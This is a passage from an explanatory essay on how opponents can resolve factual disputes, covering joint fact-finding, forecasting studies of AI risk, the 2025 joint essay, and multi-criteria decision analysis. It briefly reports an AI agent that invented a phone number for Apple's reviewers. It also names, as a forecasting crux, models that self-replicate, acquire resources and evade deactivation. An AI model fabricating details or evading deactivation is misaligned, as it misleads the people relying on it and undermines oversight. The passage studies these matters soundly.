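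Karl and colleagues nevertheless count this as a success. The residents learned to work together, and they set up cancer screening, help with giving up smoking and a programme to reduce radon in homes. These measures were worthwhile whether or not the mill was to blame. But the group had set out to answer a factual question and failed, even though the question was about cancers that had already happened.

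### Nuclear power in 2007

The best test of joint fact-finding on a forecast came when interest in nuclear power revived in the United States. The Keystone Center, a Colorado non-profit, brought together 27 people for about a year, including a director at the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and the head of the nuclear programme at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

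In The Keystone Center's *Nuclear Power Joint Fact-Finding* (2007), the participants reached agreement on cost. They accepted that recent construction was the best guide to future costs, and they built their own spreadsheet model to see how much each assumption mattered. The low case came to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour over a plant's lifetime and the high case to 11.1 cents. More than half of the gap came from the cost of building the plant. The industry's representatives endorsed figures well above many estimates from reactor vendors and the government, which is hard to imagine if each side had hired its own analysts.

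The group also worked out how much nuclear power would have to grow to make a large contribution to limiting climate change. Replacing enough coal power to avoid a billion tonnes of carbon a year after fifty years would take 1,070 gigawatts of new reactors, including replacements for plants that would retire, or about 21 gigawatts a year on average. Everyone agreed that the industry would have to return immediately to its fastest growth ever, that of 1981 to 1990, and sustain it for fifty years.

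But they reached no consensus on whether this would happen. Some members thought capacity would hardly grow and might shrink. Others thought the industry could expand fast enough to provide a substantial part of the reduction. They still disagreed after a year of discussion, even though they were working from the same history and arithmetic.

The participants also disagreed about the risk of rare disasters. The regulator's assessments showed that American plants met its safety goal, but some participants doubted that anyone could measure the chance of a very unlikely catastrophe well enough to say so. The group was also divided over how well the plants were protected against attack, although some of its members held security clearances and had studied the measures in place.

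Even the agreement on cost did not last. Within about a year, Jim Harding, the participant responsible for the economic analysis, told Grist that a reasonable range was now 12 to 17 cents, entirely above the group's range. The group had warned that shortages of parts and skilled workers could push costs up further, but its range did not allow for such a rise. A range that opponents will sign may simply cover the estimates they brought with them, without accounting for how far all of those estimates might be wrong.

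### How strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence comes from people describing their own work. The account of the Maine dispute comes from a book chapter co-written by a manager at the Consensus Building Institute, which mediated the dispute. Lawrence Susskind, one of the three writers who retell the case as a success, founded that institute. CONCUR's mediators wrote up the CALFED case, and CAO and The Keystone Center reported on processes they had run. Insiders know the details and can be candid, as the Maine case shows, but they are probably less likely to publish an account of a process that failed early.

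None of these cases has a comparison group, such as a similar town that argued over a similar mill without a mediator. The Guadalupe parties might have settled anyway, since the groups threatening to sue had already said they would prefer to negotiate. Parties who enter joint fact-finding have agreed to cooperate, so they may do better than others whatever procedure they use.

Ruell and colleagues found very little empirical evaluation of how methods like joint fact-finding perform in different conditions. They reported that researchers had judged collaborative approaches largely by what participants thought of them, and cited a study showing that participants' impressions are not a valid guide to environmental results. In *Joint Fact-Finding in Practice*, Schenk, Vogel and colleagues (2016) proposed ten criteria for evaluating the method, such as broad representation and credible results.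 They applied the criteria to only one case, after it had ended, and one of them had helped to run it.

The accounts are more useful for identifying preconditions, because the same ones keep appearing. One is that every party needs a reason to settle, such as the threat of a lawsuit on the Guadalupe or the deadline for CALFED. A party that benefits from delay can always ask for more research. This is a serious obstacle for AI policy, because opponents of a new rule get what they want as long as the deadlock continues.

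The money also has to come from a source that both sides trust. Nine of the eleven organisations that funded the Keystone nuclear project were power companies, a reactor manufacturer or the industry's association. The findings don't seem to favour the industry, but a sceptic could easily object to them because of who funded the project. Adler adds that a political leader should sponsor the process and connect it to a formal decision, since otherwise the report may have no effect. The parties also need enough time and technical help for people without a scientific background to take part.

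### When the question is a forecast

Karl and colleagues want to use science to forecast what will happen if nobody acts, which is called a baseline. Experts can measure a river's temperature, count cancers or study a past baseline, but they cannot measure a forecast. At the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine in Mongolia, herders and the company jointly chose experts to find out how the herders' livelihoods had changed over ten years and how much of the change the mine had caused. According to CAO, the findings narrowed the disagreement, and the parties signed final agreements in 2017. For a future baseline, the parties can agree only on the data, the models and a range of results.

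Parties who disagree about how likely an event is can still study together what would follow if it happened. In Rotterdam, the managers of roads, electricity, gas pipes and sewers wanted to know how vulnerable their systems were to climate change. They agreed to study one hypothetical flood in one district of about 15 square kilometres, five days after the water arrived. Schenk and colleagues report that each network was fairly robust alone, but that a failure in one could spread to the others. The participants accepted this finding without having to agree on how likely the flood was. However, they had no history of conflict, and they ran out of time and money before they could consider what the findings meant for policy.

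Opposed parties can also build a forecasting model together, so that nobody can easily dismiss its results. The US Army Corps of Engineers has done this in disputes over water, with mixed success. Ruell and colleagues describe a study of water planning in New Mexico in which most participants trusted a model if they trusted the people who built it. But when the model contradicted a common belief, they were more inclined to doubt the model than the belief. Agreeing on a model beforehand helps less than it might seem, because people can withdraw their trust once they see its results.

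Agreement on a range may not change anyone's vote either. In the earlier invented example, party A gave the fast future a 30% chance, party B gave it 5%, and the rule was worth adopting above 12.5%. If joint research led both to accept a range of 5% to 30%, A could still support the rule and B could still oppose it. To settle their disagreement, the range would have to fall entirely above or below 12.5%. Joint research might do more for party C, who shared A's forecast but expected companies to evade the rule, because researchers can study how companies have responded to similar rules.

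People with opposed views on AI could also use joint fact-finding to agree on how quickly research would have to speed up for AI to automate it by a certain year, just as the nuclear group agreed on how fast the industry would have to build. Both sides could then measure progress against that pace as the years passed. This would not settle the dispute at once, since the nuclear group still disagreed about whether the industry would build fast enough.

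For projections this uncertain, Mostashari recommends using scenarios to mark out the possible futures and then looking for strategies that do well across them. The parties don't have to agree on a forecast to do this.

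## What happened when people with opposed AI forecasts investigated together

Since 2022, people who expect very different things from AI have tried several times to find out together why they disagree. They chose questions together and put their forecasts in writing, so anyone can check whether their views moved closer and whether the forecasts they shared came true. None of these efforts was a full joint fact-finding, because no government agency convened them and no decision depended on the result.

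Much of this work is a search for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change what a party believes about the matter in dispute. If a farmer opposes a dam only because she thinks the rock beneath it is weak, the strength of the rock is a crux for her, but the effect on fish is not. One way to look for cruxes is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate a question as a team, often with a neutral umpire. Each side must first show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Before they see any results, the two sides then agree on what evidence would move each of them towards the other.

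### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

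Critics thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time with the best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller and more intensive study that the Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this explanation. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved the experts in this concerned group.

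Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts of ten minutes each. They turned the most promising into more precise questions that took about an hour.

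The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them explained that, in the months when GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were responding to AI risk better than they had expected. So part of this small convergence came from the news rather than the discussion.

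The two sides understood each other's arguments but gave them different weight, so misunderstanding does not explain the result well. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in terms that closely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics knew, for example, that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem, and the concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

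### How the researchers measured a crux

For each candidate crux, the participants estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a person's two conditional forecasts have to average out to their current one.

In the researchers' illustration, a concerned participant forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If the average differed from 25%, the participant would already have a reason to change the forecast.

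The researchers scored a crux by how much learning the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. For a forecast p that the catastrophe will happen, they measured uncertainty as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), using logarithms to base 10. In the illustration, a forecast of 25% gives an uncertainty of 0.244, and learning the answer would lower it to 0.232 on average, a reduction of about 5%. At least half of the concerned participants had a question that would reduce their uncertainty by about 5%, and at least half of the sceptics had one that would reduce theirs by about 10%.

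A question scores high only if the event it asks about would change forecasts a lot and has a fair chance of happening. The sceptics said their forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The question still scored low because they put the chance of such incidents at about 0.2%.

The best crux that the two groups shared was whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways of replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. Unlike the illustration, this crux refers to a particular event, so it can be settled.

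That crux is still unresolved and has four years left. In October 2026 METR reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It would be hard to reach that conclusion about a model that had all three abilities. Even a "yes" might not end the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect dangerous AI may take a "yes" to mean a model that resists powerful governments, while sceptics imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

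Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether METR had found the three abilities by the deadline would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The group medians show why the gap would narrow so little. If METR found the abilities, the sceptics' median forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and the concerned group's would stay at 25%. If METR did not find them, the concerned group's would fall only to about 23%.

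A small change in belief can still change a vote if it crosses the probability at which a policy becomes worth its cost. If a safety rule were worth its cost only when the risk exceeded 0.5%, METR's finding would lead the median sceptic to support it, although the two sides' forecasts would still be 24 points apart. One sceptic in the study argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

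### Why the forecasts stayed apart

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI would transform the world. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

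The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Few events before 2030 could test either assumption.

The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions due by 2030, the best crux for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all if the alignment researchers had changed theirs. This could be a problem for joint fact-finding on AI, which depends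 on experts whom both sides accept. It also means that research into one side's main uncertainty may do little to persuade the other.

Some questions that people often argue about were not cruxes for the median participant in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI models before their release. With only 22 participants, chance could explain much of the ranking of the questions. The study is stronger evidence that eight weeks of well-organised discussion did not produce agreement, but the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and legislators with less settled views might be easier to persuade.

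### The 2025 workshop on automated AI research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together leading AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, including people from AI companies and government, for a closed day-and-a-half workshop. They discussed how far AI can automate AI research, the question that matters most to the fast-progress view. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants repeatedly talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, of which they describe four.

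In the explosion model, AI automates a growing share of AI research. The first systems might make researchers 20% more productive, but later ones multiply their output by 10, then 100, then 1,000, because each generation helps build the next. Tasks that are hard to automate at first do not stay hard for long. The fizzle model starts the same way, but each improvement in AI yields too little extra progress to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.

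The third picture is based on Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI speeds up only some steps of a project, the remaining steps limit how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does half of the work 100 times faster. The project then takes 50.5 days, which is slightly less than twice as fast. In the expanding pie model, research may still speed up a great deal, but people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. People therefore remain central to the research, however much of the old work AI takes over.

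The workshop's most discouraging finding was that both camps can explain away evidence against them, so new evidence may not soon show which model is right. For example, AI models in 2025 were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame inadequate software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI automated more research tasks, the fast-progress camp thought the next round of automation was closer. The slow-progress camp could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that automation would soon stall.

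Neither reply is unreasonable, since a single result is compatible with several models. But a person who can reconcile every possible result with their view has no crux. This is why participants in an adversarial collaboration commit themselves before the results arrive, which the workshop participants had not done.

Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare now, though they differed widely on how likely it is. They also wanted better indicators. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments to generating ideas and setting strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Since full automation requires those rungs, clear evidence might appear only shortly before it happens, which makes it hard to use such indicators as triggers.

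Another disagreement at the workshop may be easier to test. Some participants thought it was obvious that AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. Researchers could measure whether AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks from less data as AI research becomes more automated. The answer matters for policy because a delay between automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them would give governments time to respond.

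### The joint essay of November 2025

Three people at the workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor, tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought in Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan and drafted a statement that all of them revised. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Two months earlier, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint essay does not offer one, since each side keeps its view of the long run and they agree about the years before it.

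The two sides' agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Until it exists, both sides expected AI to be a normal technology, mostly a tool that would not work alone for long periods. When AI automated one part of the research process, another part would limit the pace, so progress would accelerate "but not dramatically so". But if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, both sides agreed that things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

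The group thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on the standard benchmarks of 2025. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and that AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely" with the prediction about strong AGI. Their median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

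They agreed on more policies than might have been expected. All of them wanted more alignment research and, because they considered alignment unsolved, safeguards that would work even if a model was misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They thought the leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models should have stronger protection. They considered the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion and to hire enough technical staff to follow the industry.

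Most of these measures are cheap compared with a pause or a licensing system, and several produce information useful in either future. They have low break-even probabilities, in the sense used in the earlier invented example, so parties with very different forecasts can accept them. This is evidence that a baseline dispute does not have to block every decision.

But the list does not cover how fast companies should develop AI, where the two forecasts lead to the most different policies. The essay does not propose a pause, training licences or limits on computing power. By July 2026 Kokotajlo and Larsen were among the six people behind the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one. The plan would also spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned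 in their original essay against drastic intervention aimed at superintelligence. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who focus on slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They granted that slowing change can gain valuable time, but called resilience the most neglected defence. The two groups still disagreed about slowing development, the measure that would cost the most and matter the most if the fast-progress view were right.

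### Testing what AI can do

The joint essay ended by calling for measurements that would show early which of the two futures was coming. Kapoor and Narayanan have since pursued this with different colleagues. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduced CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Its 17 founding researchers came from universities, government, industry and non-profits and had a range of expectations about AI.

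An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent a long, messy task in the real world, and people judge the result by studying what the agent did. The group argues that benchmarks can overstate progress because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Benchmarks can also understate progress, for example when an agent fails only because it can't pass a website's check for human users. However, each open-world evaluation covers only one or a few tasks, is hard to repeat, and needs expert judges.

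In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, because it couldn't find login details the team had given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, only $25 of it for building and submitting the app. A month before publishing the result, the team warned Apple that it might soon receive thousands of such submissions.

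The second test concerned AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

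The agents did all of the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' early ones, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and settled for weak negative results. AI reviewers in the agents' setup repeatedly pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar failings, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

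Twelve members of the team recorded predictions before seeing any results, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected everything the team found. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Seven of eleven also expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the team found no sign of this.

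The evidence is limited. The team studied only two papers, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the agents' versions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, which could have affected the design and interpretation. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into early conclusions. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still cited these results and planned to repeat the tests with better models.

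The experiment was not a full adversarial collaboration either, because nobody from Kokotajlo's group was among its authors. The team said in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in its core group in future. Without them, the results are unlikely to settle much. Those who expect fast progress can reply that companies may not need open-ended research if agents keep improving on tasks with clear scores, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that this is possible. The team also expects that other bottlenecks might slow progress even if agents learn to do open-ended research. The CSET workshop described this pattern. An adversarial collaboration could avoid it if both sides stated before the next round what they would conclude from an acceptance and from a rejection.

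### When both sides agree and are wrong

The joint essay's forecasts are now a year old, and the results so far are mixed. The prediction about benchmarks is on track, since AI had already begun to saturate most of the major ones when CRUX started. The prediction about everyday tasks runs to the end of 2029, and so far it is consistent with the behavior of an agent that lost its login details and made up a phone number. The expectation that AI would not work alone for long periods already looks wrong for engineering of the kind in the second CRUX test, where the agents worked for six days and did all the engineering alone.

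The agreement about timing, which one side had only barely accepted, ended after a year of new evidence. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to do all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028. The two groups may also disagree about whether research has accelerated dramatically. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but the essay gave no threshold for "dramatically", so each side can choose its own.

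The forecast about new science was the least accurate. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

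The essay's forecast was about early 2029, but AI is very unlikely to lose the ability by then. The forecast might still hold if mathematics does not count as science, or if "independently" means choosing the problem as well as solving it. People had posed all three problems, and the CRUX results suggest that agents still struggle to decide what is worth investigating. Still, most readers in 2025 would have taken the forecast to rule out what OpenAI's model did in May 2026. Both sides had accepted the forecast, and it failed more than two years early.

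Agreement between opponents usually makes a claim more credible, since each side has a reason to look for faults in the other's claims. Their agreement is weaker evidence when both sides rely on the same experience. In 2025 both groups were looking at the same models and failures, so they could easily make the same mistake.

The Institute's 2022 tournament gives a stricter test because its questions had fixed terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including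 the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with individual participants' beliefs about long-term risks. So although the experts' AI forecasts were more accurate and they worried more about AI, the scores are not a reason to trust their long-run forecasts more. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, but the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

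The 2023 study asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median forecast was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. The answer would hardly have changed either group's forecast of catastrophe. The concerned group said its forecast would be 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, and the sceptics' would have stayed close to 0.1% either way. Even a surprise as large as those of 2026 can therefore leave a disagreement about catastrophe unchanged.

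The joint essay's policy recommendations have held up better than its forecasts. The essay recommends measures intended to make sense in any future, so audits and whistleblower protection are no less useful because AI proved theorems sooner than expected. A plan that assumed AI would make no discoveries before 2029 would now need rewriting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects experts' predictions of AI progress over time. It can show when people change their forecasts and after what news, whereas the eight-week study could do little more than compare forecasts from its beginning and end. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. According to the Institute, one of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

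## Multi-criteria decision analysis

A legislature has to consider several criteria, such as safety, innovation and cost, whereas the participants in the 2023 study argued for eight weeks about only the chance of a catastrophe. Legislators may also differ in how much they care about each criterion. In multi-criteria decision analysis, the scores mostly record what people expect an option to do, and the weights record how much they care about each criterion, so the parties can see whether they disagree about expectations or priorities.

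### How the method works

The parties first agree on the decision they face, the options and the objectives. The options should include doing nothing, so that the parties can tell whether the others would improve matters. The parties then break each objective into criteria precise enough to score. "Public safety" is too broad, for example, but a specialist can judge how well a waste store would protect people from radiation for the next 300 years. The criteria shouldn't overlap, because that would count the same harm twice.

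Specialists usually score the options, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The group has to define both ends of each scale. A safety score of 0 might mean the worst outcome any option could lead to, and 100 might mean no harm at all.

The weights are harder to set. A criterion's weight should reflect how much the difference between the two ends of its scale matters in this decision, but people tend to judge how important the criterion is in general. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), the main report of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, gives the example of buying a car. Cost may be very important to the buyer, but if all the cars cost about the same, it shouldn't affect the choice much.

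*Swing weights* reflect how much a party values raising each criterion's score from 0 to 100. To find them, a party can imagine an option that scores 0 on everything and decide which criterion it would most like to raise to 100. That criterion gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. If a party gives 100 points to safety and 25 to innovation, dividing each by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

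The analyst multiplies an option's score on each criterion by the criterion's weight and adds the results to get the option's total. The analyst then runs a sensitivity test, changing some of the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes. A group can also decide without weights, using only a table of how the options perform. The British government's manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, has a chapter on this.

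### Adding futures to the formula

So far each option has one score on each criterion, although a rule might do a lot of good in one future and none in another. The parties can instead score every option in each future and weight the results by probability:

V = Σ p(f) × [Σ w(c) × s(c, f)]

Here V is the option's value, p(f) is the probability of future f, w(c) is the weight of criterion c, and s(c, f) is the option's score on that criterion in that future. The outer sum runs over the futures and the inner one over the criteria.

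Suppose a legislature is again considering a rule for companies that train large AI models, and everyone accepts these scores, along with weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for innovation.

| Option | Future | Safety | Innovation | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Fast | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| Rule | Slow | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| No rule | Fast | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| No rule | Slow | 100 | 100 | 100 |

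As in the earlier invented example, party A gives the fast future a 30% chance and party B gives it 5%. For A, the rule is worth 0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 88 = 83.2, and having no rule is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76. For B, the rule is worth 87.2 and no rule is worth 96. A ranks the rule first and B ranks it last, although they agree on every score and weight.

A change in the weights can have the same effect as a change in the forecast. If B raises the weight on safety to 0.95, the rule scores 96.05 and having no rule scores 95.25. B now supports the rule but still gives the fast future only a 5% chance.

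The rule adds 80 points for safety in the fast future and subtracts 60 points for innovation in both futures. If w is the weight on safety and p is the probability of the fast future, the rule is worth adopting when 80wp is greater than 60(1 − w). With a safety weight of 0.8, the break-even probability is 18.75%, which lies between A's forecast and B's. With a weight of 0.95, it is about 4%, which is below both forecasts.

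The same formula gives the safety weight at which each party changes its mind. A wants the rule if the weight is above about 0.71, and B wants it only if the weight is above about 0.94. If both parties' weights lie between those figures, they disagree about the rule because their forecasts differ. If both weights are below 0.71, neither party wants the rule, even though A worries more about a fast future.

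The parties can therefore use the method to find exactly where they disagree. But it can't settle a baseline dispute by itself, because the calculation doesn't show whether 30% or 5% is right.

If the parties leave the futures out of the analysis, they put their forecasts into the scores instead. A would give "no rule" a single safety score of 70, because it sees a 30% chance of a score of 0 and a 70% chance of 100. B would give it 95. Their totals would be the same as before, but they would seem to disagree about how safe "no rule" is. An expert asked for the correct score would first have to choose a forecast.

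### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets because it thought they too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. After public hearings, each side called on ballistics experts for support.

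In a 1976 study of a dispute over bullets, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought that policy makers and ballistics experts had taken on each other's jobs. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that the policy makers were judging ballistics without the training, while the ballistics experts were making policy badly. Both groups were arguing over particular bullets without saying what a bullet ought to achieve.

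Hammond and Adelman first found that the policy makers cared about a bullet's stopping power, how likely it was to cause serious injury and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on all three. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with equal weights and found a bullet that had more stopping power than the department's standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it.

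The new bullet would have scored higher than the old one however the three criteria were weighted, because it did better on all of them. This was possible because stopping power depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. So the case is good evidence for separating facts from values, but it doesn't show that opponents will accept a loss on one criterion in return for a gain on another. The facts were also unusually easy to establish, because experts could study the bullets, whereas the argument for an AI licensing law depends partly on a forecast.

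### Water plans in British Columbia

British Columbia used a version of the method to change how its dams release water. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, had built most of them before environmental rules existed, and in the 1990s people fought over the damage to fish. The province announced a new planning process in 1996, and its guidelines were finalised in 1998. Industry Canada (2009) describes the guidelines as a step-by-step approach based on multi-attribute methods, another name for much the same techniques.

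A committee of local residents, government agencies, environmental groups and the utility worked on each plan, and First Nations took part in many of them. The committees set objectives, chose a measure for each one, invented different ways of operating the dam and compared the results. The steps published by the province's Ministry of Forests, Lands and Natural Resource Operations (2016) also include documenting both agreement and disagreement.

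*Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 22 of the 23 committees reached consensus. Mattison was the provincial official in charge of water rights throughout the planning, so this is not an independent assessment, though the count is easy to check. The method probably deserves only part of the credit. The government agreed to compensate BC Hydro for lost electricity, up to $50 million a year for the whole programme, so the utility had less reason to block a plan. The committees also knew that the province would decide if they didn't agree.

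The exception was the Cheakamus River, north of Vancouver, where the committee met 25 times in three years and compared 25 ways of running the dam. Late in the process, eight of the 16 remaining members decided that the measures for fish were inadequate because they didn't properly count artificial side channels as habitat. These members wanted higher flows and several more years of monitoring. The other eight, including BC Hydro and the federal fisheries department, accepted the computer model, which favoured lower flows. BC Hydro submitted a plan for lower flows, with the disagreement on record. After public hearings, the province approved a revised version in 2006, with more water for rafting in July and August.

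Another committee reached consensus despite disagreeing about how water releases would affect fish in the Bridge River. Some expected higher flows to create more habitat, while others expected faster water to make the habitat worse. The committee recommended releasing three cubic metres of water a second for four years, then trying one and later six cubic metres a second, and monitoring the fish throughout. In the first trial, the number of young salmon and trout rose, mainly because water returned to a stretch below the dam that had been dry for decades. Farther downstream, the total hardly changed, and there were fewer young chinook salmon. A working group of the utility, the agencies and the St'át'imc Nation chose to test six cubic metres a second next.

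The Bridge River committee didn't have to agree on how the fish would respond, because it could try one flow and then another. A legislature can't settle disagreements about the pace of AI progress this way, but it could test some effects of a rule, for example by licensing a few companies first and measuring how long the checks take and what they find.

### Radioactive waste in Britain

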